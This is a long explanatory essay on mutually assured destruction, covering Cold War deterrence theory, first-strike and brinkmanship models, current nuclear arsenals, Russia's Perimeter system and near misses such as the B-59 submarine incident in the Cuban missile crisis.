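# Mutually assured destruction and whether it would survive human expansion into space

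## What is mutually assured destruction?

Mutually assured destruction, or MAD, is a condition in which each of two nuclear-armed states can inflict unacceptable damage on the other even after absorbing a first strike. Neither can expect to gain by starting a nuclear war, because the state that attacks first still loses its cities. The United States and the Soviet Union reached that condition in the 1960s, and the United States and Russia are still in it. People also use the name for an American policy of that decade, and much of the argument about MAD comes from confusing the condition with the policy.

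Strategists developed the idea of mutually assured destruction for rivals on one planet, about half an hour apart by missile. Whether it would survive if weapons, and eventually whole societies, moved into space depends on how much it relies on the destructive power of nuclear weapons and how much on the rivals sharing a planet and being so close.

### The basic terms

Deterrence means preventing an action by convincing the actor that it can expect to lose more than it gains. According to a study text that the US Air Force gave its staff college students in 1976, reprinted in part in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001), deterrence depends on forces that threaten something the opponent values, the will to use them, and an opponent who believes in both. Even a superb arsenal therefore deters very little if the rival thinks its owner would never fire it.

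A first strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. Second-strike capability means having forces that can survive such an attack and retaliate. Disarming a rival is much harder than keeping the ability to retaliate, because a first strike must find and destroy nearly all of the rival's weapons, including those in hardened or scattered sites, while retaliation requires only that some weapons survive.

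Strategists distinguish counterforce targeting, which aims at an opponent's weapons and command systems, from countervalue targeting, which aims at cities and industry. The two overlap in practice because many military targets are close to cities.

The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack depends on three ways of basing weapons: in silos, on bombers and on submarines. A missile silo is a reinforced underground tube, so an attacker has to land an accurate warhead very close to each one, but silos cannot move and the attacker knows where they are. Bombers are easy targets on a runway. However, their crews can take off on warning, and leaders can call them back, which nobody can do with a ballistic missile. Submarines hide in the ocean and are the hardest of the three to find, but it is also harder for the people who would give the order to communicate with them. An attacker who found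 a way to destroy one of these forces would still face the other two.

The United States has nuclear-armed land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, and is now replacing all three. The Sentinel missile is to replace the Minuteman III, the Columbia-class submarine the Ohio class, and the B-21 bomber the B-2A (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*). Sentinel is at least four years late, and the Minuteman III will stay in its silos until 2050 or later.

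### Retaliation as a recommendation

Bernard Brodie, a strategist at Yale, had the core of the idea within about a year of Hiroshima. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the bomb, had described it as a weapon for aggressors and said that surprise and terror were part of its nature. Brodie (1946) replied in *Implications for Military Policy* that this was true only if the attacker had no retaliation to fear. A state gains very little by destroying its enemy's cities a few hours before losing its own. A good chance of retaliation, or even the belief that there was a good chance, would be enough to deter an attack. Brodie wrote that the main purpose of the American military had until then been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

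Brodie meant this as a recommendation, though later readers sometimes took it as a law of nature. He thought the bomb would encourage aggression if a state could use it without fear of substantial retaliation, so the first step in any security programme had to be a guarantee of retaliation in kind. It was hard to know how demanding that guarantee would be in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb and only aircraft could carry one further than about 200 miles.

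Twelve years later both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, and many politicians and commentators had come to believe that the stalemate would last without any effort to maintain it. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, thought they were badly wrong. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959, Wohlstetter (1958) examined a journalist's claim that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. This would work only if the bombs could still reach their targets after a Soviet attack. Even if the bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything except being inside the bomb crater, Wohlstetter put the chance that any one of them would survive at about one in a million.

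On this analysis, a retaliatory force must do six things: operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. Failures at the last five steps compound. If each step had an independent 80 percent chance of success (an illustrative figure), only about a third of the force would destroy its targets. The attacker also chooses when to strike and can concentrate on the step where the force looks weakest.

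Wohlstetter checked some comforting beliefs against the public record. Many people thought that a third of American bombers were in the air at any time, ready for combat. Congressional hearings in 1956 had put average flying time at 31 hours a month, or about 4 percent of the time, and that included aircraft without bombs. Brodie had written that it would matter relatively little if one side had more bombs. Wohlstetter answered, in effect, that what matters is how many weapons are left after an attack, which depends at least as much on basing, warning and communications as on how many there were before it.

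### McNamara's numbers

Before adopting assured destruction, Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, proposed aiming at Soviet forces first and sparing cities. He described this approach, known as counterforce, in a speech at Ann Arbor in June 1962. A counterforce plan has no natural stopping point, because every new Soviet missile is a new target. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, responded by asking for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles. William Kaufmann, one of McNamara's aides, remembered him repeatedly asking, "What's the ceiling on this thing?"

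Assured destruction gave the United States a basis for limiting the size of its nuclear force. In its best-known form, the criterion required that American forces, after a Soviet surprise attack, could still kill between a fifth and a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of the country's industry. The State Department's *Editorial Note* summarises the calculations behind it, made by the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office. One hundred delivered warheads of one megaton each (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT) would kill about 37 million people, 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. Two hundred would raise those shares to 21 and 72 percent. Past a few hundred delivered warheads, more spending would add little destruction. So McNamara, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, recommended holding the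 Minuteman force at 1,000 missiles, a tenth of what Strategic Air Command had wanted, alongside 31 submarines with the new Poseidon missile.

The criterion changed over time. The archive title of a top-secret memorandum to the president, *Intolerable Punishment to Any Industrialized Nation* (McNamara, 1964), states the standard. In a statement to Congress early in 1965, McNamara defined it as destroying a quarter to a third of the population and about two-thirds of industry. By January 1968 the requirement had fallen to the lower pair of numbers. Soviet forces had grown in the meantime, so the drop is odd if the figures measured what Soviet leaders could bear to lose.

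In a September 1967 speech quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, McNamara said that 400 one-megaton weapons would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of its industry. These numbers are often confused with the criterion, but they were an estimate of what a given force could do. The industrial figure also differs from the Systems Analysis figures, in which half as many warheads destroy 72 percent of industry. Kaufmann later called assured destruction "a white lie" and said that its main use was to fend off the Air Force. Nobody had discovered how much destruction would deter the Soviet Union, so the percentages are best read as a budgeting rule that also provided a plausible deterrent.

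### Schelling and Kahn

The economist Thomas Schelling thought it could be good news if both sides can meet a standard like McNamara's. Herman Kahn, a RAND physicist who later founded the Hudson Institute, thought relying on this situation was reckless. In *Space-Based Counterforce in the Second Nuclear Age*, Ziarnick (2015) draws on the strategist Keith Payne to describe the dispute, and sides with Kahn.

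Schelling worried about what he called "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". If each side can disarm the other by going first, each has a reason to strike merely because the other might, even if neither wants a war. Forces that can survive a first strike remove that reason. Measures to protect one's own population can therefore be dangerous. A state with good missile defences and shelters looks like a state preparing to attack, since it could hope to block whatever retaliation was left after its first strike. For this reason, Schelling thought mutual vulnerability was stabilising.

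Kahn wanted American superiority, with weapons and defences good enough to prevail in a nuclear war and keep much of the population alive. *Alternatives to Assured Destruction* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972) collected the arguments for this posture. On this view, an aggressor is deterred by the prospect of ending the war worse off than its opponent, which no absolute number of deaths can guarantee. A threat of mutual suicide is also hard to believe when it is made to protect an ally, because an aggressor may doubt that an American president would accept a hundred million deaths at home to defend West Germany. And if deterrence fails, a country that has planned only for revenge has no means of limiting the damage.

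That last point is strong, and Schelling's position has no real reply except to make failure less likely. But Kahn's remedy has a structural problem. Two rivals can both have secure second-strike forces, but only one can be superior, so seeking superiority gives the weaker state a standing reason to build. Boylan and colleagues argued that a poorer rival gives up once it sees that it cannot win, as France did several times in its naval races with Britain in the nineteenth century. The Soviet Union did not give up. In the same paper, they conceded that a first strike able to cut American losses to a tolerable level, feasible around 1960, had since become very difficult to achieve. By 1972, then, the superiority the United States could hope for would have left it far from safe.

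### A condition and a policy

McNamara wanted the United States to be able to destroy the Soviet Union. Donald Brennan, an opponent of the doctrine and a colleague of Kahn's at the Hudson Institute, pointed out that the destruction would run both ways. He added the word "mutual", which gave him the mocking acronym he wanted, MAD. Brennan accepted that technology might make the condition unavoidable for a time, but he objected to welcoming it and to deliberately building a system whose failure would exterminate millions of civilians. *Air & Space Forces Magazine* dates the coinage to a 1969 *New York Times* article. Other accounts date it to 1962, which would mean the term predates the doctrine.

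MAD can refer to a condition or a policy. The condition exists if enough weapons on each side would survive an attack and reach their targets, whatever either government says about it. The policy is to accept that condition and plan around it, for instance by declining to build defences that might upset it. Either can exist without the other. Njolstad (1994), in *In Search of Superiority*, dates assured destruction as American strategy to 1964–73, with different doctrines before and after. In 1974 Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger moved towards more selective strikes on military targets, and in 1980 President Carter approved a further step in that direction. Throughout these changes in strategy, the Soviet Union could still destroy the United States.

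Even in the 1960s, assured destruction governed how many weapons the Pentagon bought far more than where it aimed them. General Russell Dougherty, a former head of Strategic Air Command, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that "We never targeted cities" and that the command's philosophy had always been counterforce, meaning strikes on military targets. The distinction would have made little difference to the tens of millions of people living near those targets.

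The distinction mattered in a public exchange of the early 1970s between Fred Iklé, a strategist who wanted an alternative to mutual deterrence, and the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky. According to a summary in the Congressional Record, Panofsky replied that looking for alternatives was futile because neither technology nor strategy could alter the fact that each country held the other hostage. If Panofsky was right, governments cannot choose to leave MAD, whatever attitude they choose to take towards it. His claim is about the technology of a particular time and place, and it could stop being true.

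### The arsenals in 2026

Nine states now have nuclear weapons. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date, estimates that these states held about 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026, down from a peak of roughly 70,300 in 1986.

| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
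| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| All nine | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and the American figure includes about 100 shorter-range bombs in Europe. India's figure of 12 is its stockpile minus its reserve. The Federation's column shows zero for India, but its world total only adds up if the 12 are included. Most of these governments publish almost nothing, so the numbers are rough, especially for Israel, Pakistan, India and North Korea.

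The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reaches the same totals. Its *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) adds that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The world total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads, and the number available for use has started to rise.

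The table lists the weapons each state owns, but as Wohlstetter warned, second-strike capability depends on what would survive an attack. China is the clearest case of a state trying to improve that capability. Its 620 warheads are about a seventh of Russia's usable stockpile, and it stores most of them away from their missiles. But Kristensen and Korda report an American assessment that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, and China is also developing an early-warning system. They interpret the deployment of a few warheads, together with such a system, as an effort to strengthen China's ability to retaliate.

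### Four stages of expansion

Space weapons were part of this subject almost from the start. Wohlstetter listed "unmanned bombardment satellites" among the weapons the United States might one day choose, and suspected that the danger of accidentally releasing a bomb would rule some of them out. Ziarnick cites 1961 Air Force studies that proposed basing counterforce weapons on large spacecraft propelled by nuclear explosions.

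Expansion beyond Earth can be divided into four stages, each of which changes the strategic problem differently. The first is Earth orbit, where satellites already support nuclear forces on the ground and where states could place weapons. The second is cislunar space, the region between Earth and the Moon, including orbits around the Moon. A spacecraft takes days to cross it, but a radio signal takes little more than a second. The third is settlement elsewhere in the solar system, such as on Mars, by communities that might eventually feed, govern and arm themselves. The fourth is expansion to other stars. Even a message travelling at the speed of light would take more than four years to reach the nearest one.

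## Why would neither side strike first?

A state might launch a nuclear first strike because it wants something only a disarmed rival would give up, or because it fears the rival is about to strike. Mutually assured destruction has to overcome both motives. Simple algebra shows that each motive weakens as more of the rival's weapons survive an attack.

### The arithmetic of a first strike

Let p be the chance that a first strike disarms the rival, V the attacker's gain if it does, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the fixed cost of mounting the attack. If waiting is worth zero, attacking pays only when

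pV − (1 − p)D − I > 0.

Rearranging gives V*, the smallest prize that would justify an attack:

V* = (I + (1 − p)D) / p.

Tan (2026) derives this threshold as a point of comparison in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper about the race to build artificial general intelligence. With D at 100 and I at 1, in arbitrary units, a prize of about 12 is enough to justify a strike that is 90 percent likely to succeed. At 50 percent, the prize has to be 102, slightly more than the damage the attacker risks. At 10 percent, it has to be 910, and it is hard to think of anything one state could take from another that would outweigh its own destruction nine times over.

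Each extra unit of threatened damage raises the threshold by (1 − p)/p, which is nine units when p is 0.1 and about a ninth of a unit when p is 0.9. More destructive bombs therefore add little deterrence if the enemy can find and destroy them first. Wohlstetter made this complaint about the ten obsolete bombers.

The formula is crude. It treats disarming the rival as all or nothing, when a real strike would leave some number of weapons. By the estimates McNamara used, even 100 delivered warheads would be a catastrophe, so a "successful" strike would have to leave almost none. The formula also assumes the attacker considers losing 10 for certain and a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 equally bad. Most leaders would probably accept a larger certain loss to avoid a small chance of ruin, which would raise the threshold. Nobody knows p, because nobody has tried a disarming strike on a nuclear power.

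The most important assumption is that waiting is worth zero. Tan contrasts the nuclear case with a race in which one side's failure ruins everyone, including a rival that held back. In that race, the damage counts equally against racing and holding back, so even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe restrains nobody. A nuclear power has a reason to hold back only if it expects that doing so will spare it from the damage.

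### The fear of being struck first

Now suppose a state thinks there is a chance q that its rival will strike first, at a cost to the state of L. Waiting is worth −qL, and the threshold falls to

V* = (I + (1 − p)D − qL) / p.

With p at 0.5 and L at 100, believing there is a one-in-four chance of being attacked cuts the threshold from 102 to 52. If q is high enough, attacking is the better choice even for a state that wants nothing from the war. Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, called the level of q at which this begins the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He defined it for payoffs of any kind, as how much worse striking first is than having no war, divided by how much worse being struck first is than having no war.

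| Chance that the strike disarms the rival | Smallest prize that justifies attacking, with no fear of attack | Fear of attack that justifies striking with nothing to gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 12 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 102 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 910 | 91% |

The percentages in the last column are optimistic, because an intact arsenal would do more damage than the remains of one. With L at 150, the 91 percent falls to 61 percent, but the difference between the rows is still large. Any warning system sometimes produces ambiguous signals, and a leader for whom striking first makes sense at an 11 percent chance of attack could start a war over one of them.

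Ellsberg applied this to a proposal to put medium-range missiles in Europe. The missiles would have been slow to launch and kept at fixed, unprotected sites, so the Soviet Union could have destroyed most of them in a surprise attack. They would therefore have been much more useful in an American first strike than in retaliation. They would have made striking first more attractive for the United States and being struck first worse for the Soviet Union, so both critical risks would have fallen. This is true even though the missiles would have threatened the Soviet Union with slightly more damage, which on the usual reasoning strengthens deterrence. Missile submarines raise the critical risks, because they add a lot to retaliation and little to a first strike. If striking first were no better than being struck, a state would wait even if it were certain that an attack was coming.

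Ellsberg mostly took q as given. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could reason their way into a war that neither wanted. The paper, later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960), begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same.

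Schelling gave each side these payoffs:

| | Rival waits | Rival attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 1 | −0.5 |
| Attack | 0.5 | 0 |

This game has two equilibria, one where both sides wait and one where both attack, because each side does better by matching its rival. Waiting yields 1 rather than 0.5 if the rival waits, and attacking yields 0 rather than −0.5 if the rival attacks. Both sides prefer the peaceful equilibrium, but each will wait only if it thinks the chance of its rival attacking is below one half.

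Schelling tried to model small fears feeding on each other until they became large ones, but could not get this to happen. In his model, each player has a known chance of attacking when it should not, whether through madness or by mistake, and the probability of a deliberate attack is either zero or one. If that chance is 20 percent for each player, both still choose to wait. If it is 80 percent for each, both attack. If it is 80 percent for one and 20 percent for the other, the more reliable player attacks in self-defence, and the less reliable one, expecting this, attacks as well.

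A gradual spiral requires something else, such as nervousness or an imperfect warning system. A warning system can miss a bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and for a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A state that becomes more afraid of attack will act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has a reason to act on weaker evidence too, and both end up less safe than if they had agreed to react more slowly. In one symmetrical version of the model, where both sides are limited to identical warning systems, they would do best with none. An agreement to react more slowly would be hard to enforce, because neither side can see how much evidence the other would require. Schelling suggested that the richer side might instead pay to improve its rival's warning system.

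### The credibility problem

The argument so far assumes that the victim of a first strike would retaliate, but it is not obvious why it would, since carrying out the threat gains nothing once deterrence has failed. If the attacker aimed at weapons and spared the cities, retaliating would invite it to destroy the cities too. If the cities are already gone, retaliating cannot bring them back. An attacker who counted on the victim to see this could ignore D.

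Let r be the chance that the victim retaliates with whatever it has left. Leaving aside fear of the rival, the threshold becomes (I + (1 − p)rD)/p. With p at 0.1, the threshold is 910 if retaliation is certain, 100 if there is a one-in-ten chance of it, and 10 if there will be none. For an all-out attack, the credibility problem is therefore less serious in practice than in theory, because the attacker would need to be very sure that the victim would choose not to retaliate.

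The problem is much more serious for anything less than an attack on the state's own territory, such as the threat to West Germany that Kahn and his colleagues discussed. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, asks why the threats of two states with secure second-strike forces do not simply cancel out, since each can do the other more harm than any conflict is worth.

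Schelling's answer to this problem was the threat that leaves something to chance. If one of two people in a rowing boat threatens to tip it over and drown them both, the other won't believe it. Rocking the boat is much more persuasive, because it may tip over even if nobody wants it to. A state can likewise fight a limited war or send an armed column towards a blockaded city, creating a situation that neither government fully controls. This lets it threaten nuclear war without having to claim that it would choose one. Schelling called this brinkmanship, and he pictured the brink as a curved slope, steeper further down, where either side might slip and drag the other along.

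The risk has to be large enough to make the rival give in, but small enough to bear until it does. An ordinary deterrent threat isn't carried out if the rival complies, so making it too large does no harm. A side that rocks the boat runs the risk from the moment it starts. A 1 percent chance of disaster for each week of defiance may be bearable for long enough to work, whereas a 50 percent chance each week would probably ruin both sides before the rival had time to give in.

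Powell calls the largest risk of a nuclear strike that a state would run in order to prevail its "resolve". In a simple version of the calculation, winning the dispute is a gain of W, backing down is a loss of S and nuclear war is a loss of D. The state should then accept a risk of up to (W + S)/(W + D), which is 9.5 percent if W and S are both 5 and D is 100. States with equal arsenals can therefore have very different resolve, because one cares more about the dispute. If both know which is more resolute, the other gives way at the start and there is no crisis. A crisis arises only if each side thinks it is probably the more resolute one. Both then reluctantly raise the risk until one backs down or they lose control of events.

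How much resolve helps a state in a nuclear crisis seems to depend on how the crisis is modelled. In a model where neither side knows the other's resolve, Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, found that the most resolute state may lose, and that a state may even become less likely to prevail as its resolve grows. Reducing misperception can also make a crisis less stable. *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, by Schram and Kenkel, analyses crises in which states also have limited ways of putting pressure on each other. It finds that more resolved actors broadly take greater risks of escalation and also do better, which is closer to the intuition that the more resolute state wins.

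Schelling's answer works only because the war might really happen. It also relies on leaders responding to danger roughly as a calculating player would. According to *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, emotions bring chance into bargaining in ways that contradict this expectation. A leader who feels humiliated, for example, might hold out long after a calculating player would stop.

### Handing retaliation to a machine

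Another answer is to take the decision to retaliate away from people who might hesitate. The Soviet Union partly did this with Perimeter, often known in the West as the Dead Hand. Soviet designers devised the system in the 1970s so that a sudden attack on the top commanders could not paralyse the arsenal. Blair (1993), a former American missile launch officer, wrote that it could launch thousands of warheads automatically. He described a test on 13 November 1984 in which the Soviet military fired two long-range missiles, 40 minutes apart, to practise responding to the death of its own leaders. American intelligence tracked the missiles but at first saw nothing unusual.

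In other accounts, Perimeter still relied on people. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* summarises the account of Valery Yarynich, who helped build the system. Officials had to switch it on during a crisis. It then used seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions. If it detected them, it tried to reach political and military leaders. It moved towards retaliation only if it could not reach them, and even then it was not fully automatic.

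Whether that is still true came into dispute in September 2026. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) describes a joint press investigation which found that Russia had greatly expanded a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) reports that one of Perimeter's developers says the modernised system can proceed without the final human decision, once someone has activated it in the relevant mode. Mikhail Khodorkovsky is an exiled opponent of the Russian government, and his account is second-hand. *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) accepts that there was a major upgrade but disputes that the system was reactivated, because Russia never switched it off. Pavel Podvig, who has studied Russian nuclear forces for decades, sees no sign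 that the basic principles of command have changed.

Perimeter was a flawed solution to the credibility problem because a machine that guarantees retaliation can deter only a rival that knows about it, and the Soviet Union kept this one secret. It may have done more to restrain Soviet leaders than to deter rivals. According to Podvig, Soviet forces had planned since the early 1970s mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate. On a warning, leaders could issue a preliminary command that fell well short of a launch order. Leaders who trust that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to launch on a radar signal that might be wrong. But the machine might also be wrong, with nobody left to overrule it.

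### An equilibrium that survives mistakes

The older theory assumed that nuclear war was the worst outcome for everybody, and then tried to explain how rational people could threaten it. The political scientist Frank Zagare and the mathematician Marc Kilgour thought this assumption was a mistake, and they drop it in *Perfect Deterrence* (2000). In their theory, a threat is credible only if the state would prefer to carry it out when the time came. Deterrence then depends on whether each side's threat would hurt, whether it is credible, and how satisfied the other side is with the status quo. Beyond a certain point, making war more destructive adds nothing to deterrence, whereas in the first-strike formula the threshold keeps rising with D.

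The theory is more consistent than the one it replaces, but it still needs an explanation for why a ruined country would prefer revenge to ending the war.

"Perfect" is a technical term here. In an ordinary equilibrium, no player gains by changing course alone, and a bluff can pass that test as long as nobody challenges it. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed stricter tests. One requires every threat to be worth carrying out if the occasion arises. Another requires the players' choices to still make sense if there is a small chance that someone makes a mistake. Deterrence that rests on a bluff both sides recognise fails both tests.

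Mutual deterrence can work as its designers intended and still end in war. In Schelling's game with a 20 percent chance of an irrational attack on each side, waiting is still the right choice, and both players make it. The chance that neither attacks is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, which leaves a 36 percent chance of war. Much smaller risks also add up over time. A 1 percent chance of accidental war each year comes to about 63 percent over a century. Estimating how fast the real risk accumulates requires looking at the historical record of false alarms and near misses.

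### Crises, arms races and smaller wars

Crisis stability means that neither side feels pressure to strike first for fear of being struck. It exists when both sides have a high critical risk. Arms-race stability means that neither side feels pressure to build more weapons because its rival might gain an advantage. The two can conflict, and a larger arsenal is sometimes more stable.

Schelling illustrated this with a country that needs 100 missiles to survive an attack, facing a rival whose missiles each have a 50 percent chance of destroying one of them. If the country has 200 missiles, the rival must fire just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it has 400, the rival needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. A small lead or a few hidden missiles could therefore be decisive when arsenals are small, but cheating would have to be on a huge scale to matter when they are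 large. Schelling said that the example was too specialised to be a strong argument for arms races. It also assumes that each missile attacks only one target, which was not true of later missiles that carried several warheads.

The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito generalised the point in a series of papers from the 1970s onwards, using a chart with one side's missiles on each axis. When both sides have many missiles, each can deter the other. In a region near the origin, both have enough to attack but neither has enough to deter, so each has a reason to strike first. Deliberate war therefore becomes less likely when an arms race takes two states out of that region, and more likely when disarmament takes them back into it. This is a good argument for being careful when disarming to zero, but a weaker one for building up, because every additional weapon could go off by accident.

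A stable nuclear balance might also encourage smaller wars. The political scientist Glenn Snyder made this argument, now known as the stability-instability paradox, in 1965. If both sides are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, fear of one no longer keeps them from fighting with conventional weapons.

Schelling's view of limited war suggests a limit to the paradox, because any fighting between nuclear powers carries some risk of getting out of hand. A later model by Powell includes both the paradox and this risk. A state that brings more military power to a dispute is more likely to get its way but also raises the risk of escalation, and the strategic balance is less stable when that trade-off is sharper. The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. The paradox seems right as a tendency but would be dangerous to rely on as a rule, because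 a government that took it literally would stop worrying about escalation in the wars where it could happen.

### Counting the rungs

Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs, leading from minor crises to all-out nuclear war. Garg (2026) models the ladder as a counting game in *Impartial Combinatorial Games and the Nuclear Escalation Ladder*. Two sides take turns climbing between one and m rungs, and whoever reaches the nuclear threshold loses. Against perfect play, the side to move loses whenever the number of rungs left is one more than a multiple of m + 1.

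If a ladder has ten rungs and each side in turn may climb one or two, the second side can always reply so that the two moves add up to three. The number of rungs left falls from ten to seven, then four, then one, and the first side has to take the last step. With eleven rungs, the first side can climb one and leave its rival facing ten. Adding intermediate options, which strategists often recommend as a way to control a crisis, could therefore help or hurt, depending on the remainder when the number of rungs is divided by three.

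This result shows that more rungs do not automatically mean more control, but it follows from a rule that each side must climb on every turn. Garg acknowledges that the model leaves out payoffs and that de-escalation would change the mathematics. If either side could stand still, nobody would have to take the last step. The version with two simultaneous crises is stranger. When both are one rung from the threshold, a side wins by crossing it in one of them, since only the last crossing counts as a loss. The model shows who would run out of moves if nobody could leave a crisis, although leaders mainly want to leave one.

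### The conditions for mutual deterrence

Mutually assured destruction needs at least five things to be true at once.

- Both sides' forces can survive a first strike, and both sides know it. One secure arsenal is not enough. Schelling pointed out that a rival who fears for its own missiles is a danger to everyone, so each side has an interest in the safety of the other's submarines.
- Both sides' populations remain vulnerable. Schelling compared the arrangement to an exchange of hostages. On this logic, a weapon that can only kill civilians is defensive, because it gives its owner no reason to go first, while an accurate weapon that can destroy missiles is the threatening kind.
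- The victim can tell who attacked. With two nuclear powers this is fairly easy, but with more, a third party might provoke a war between the other two.
- Leaders have time to decide. Schelling, writing for an Air Force readership, connected this to survivability in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*: a force that can survive an attack does not have to react at once to what may be a false alarm.
- Leaders value what the other side threatens, and can tolerate the peace they have. Ellsberg noted that deterrence can weaken without any change in the weapons if "no war" starts to look bad enough, for instance to a government that is losing a limited war or facing an uprising at home.

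## Has deterrence kept the peace, or has luck?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In the 77 years since, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war, and the United States has never fought a large war with the Soviet Union or Russia. Mutual deterrence would explain this. But perhaps neither side would have started another world war anyway, or perhaps leaders ran serious risks and were lucky.

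To judge whether deterrence or luck kept the peace, historians can check how crises ended, how false alarms unfolded and whether governments behaved as though they believed in mutual assured destruction. They have no Cold War without nuclear weapons to use as a comparison.

### Did nuclear weapons prevent a third world war?

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz was the most confident that nuclear weapons kept the peace. Governments often start conventional wars because they wrongly expect to win at a bearable cost. Nuclear weapons make that mistake much less likely, since even a badly informed leader can see that a few surviving warheads would ruin the country. Mueller's *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* quotes Waltz and Robert Art as calling the probability of war between America and Russia "practically nil" for this reason. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, who named the period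 "the long peace" in 1986, gave only part of the credit to nuclear weapons and the rest to other factors, including the simplicity of a world with two superpowers, how little their economies depended on each other, and the reconnaissance satellites that let each side count the other's missiles.

John Mueller thinks the peace would probably have held without nuclear weapons. Both superpowers had just been through the Second World War, were fairly content with what they had gained from it, and already knew that a repeat would be a disaster. Nuclear war would be worse than another conventional world war, but he argues that countries reasonably satisfied with their position would avoid both.

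Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, replied that a country can win a conventional world war, but that in an all-out nuclear war neither side could protect itself, so neither could profit. He seems right about this difference. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people between 1941 and 1945 and still came out dominating eastern Europe, an outcome that is hard to imagine after a nuclear exchange. However, this only shows that nuclear weapons would have restrained a leader tempted by war, and Mueller claims that no leader was tempted.

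The peace also began before mutual assured destruction (MAD) was possible. In the early 1950s, Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots over Korea, and both governments kept quiet about it to stop the war from spreading, even though the Soviet Union could not yet have destroyed the United States. Something weaker than MAD must have kept the peace for the first ten years or so.

The peace may not be unusual enough to need a special explanation. Europe's great powers went 43 years without fighting each other before 1914. Using records of wars between states since 1823, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset estimated in 2018 that the calm since 1945 would have to last at least another century before statisticians could distinguish it from a long random lull.

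### What happened in the near misses

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States blockaded Cuba to force out Soviet missiles, was probably the most dangerous moment. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, cites President Kennedy's guess that the chance of nuclear war had been one in three. Kennedy did not calculate this figure, but he was making many of the decisions that mattered.

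Its most famous incident took place on the Soviet submarine B-59, one of four diesel submarines that each carried a nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2022) has collected the evidence. American ships hunted B-59 until its batteries ran down and it had to surface on the night of 27 October. Aircraft then flew low over the conning tower, shining searchlights and firing cannon. According to Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, Captain Valentin Savitsky thought war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were only signalling. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

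Ketov was not on board, and none of the others who told similar stories saw the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov saw it, but in his only known public account, a 1997 talk reprinted as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he claimed no credit for preventing a launch. He said the searchlights dazzled the captain so badly that he could not give orders, and by the time the captain could see again, it was clear the plane was firing past the boat. Arkhipov did admit that the captain might instinctively have dived and taken the firing for an attack. He had a motive to play the incident down, since he thought the newspaper that first reported it wanted to defame the Soviet navy.

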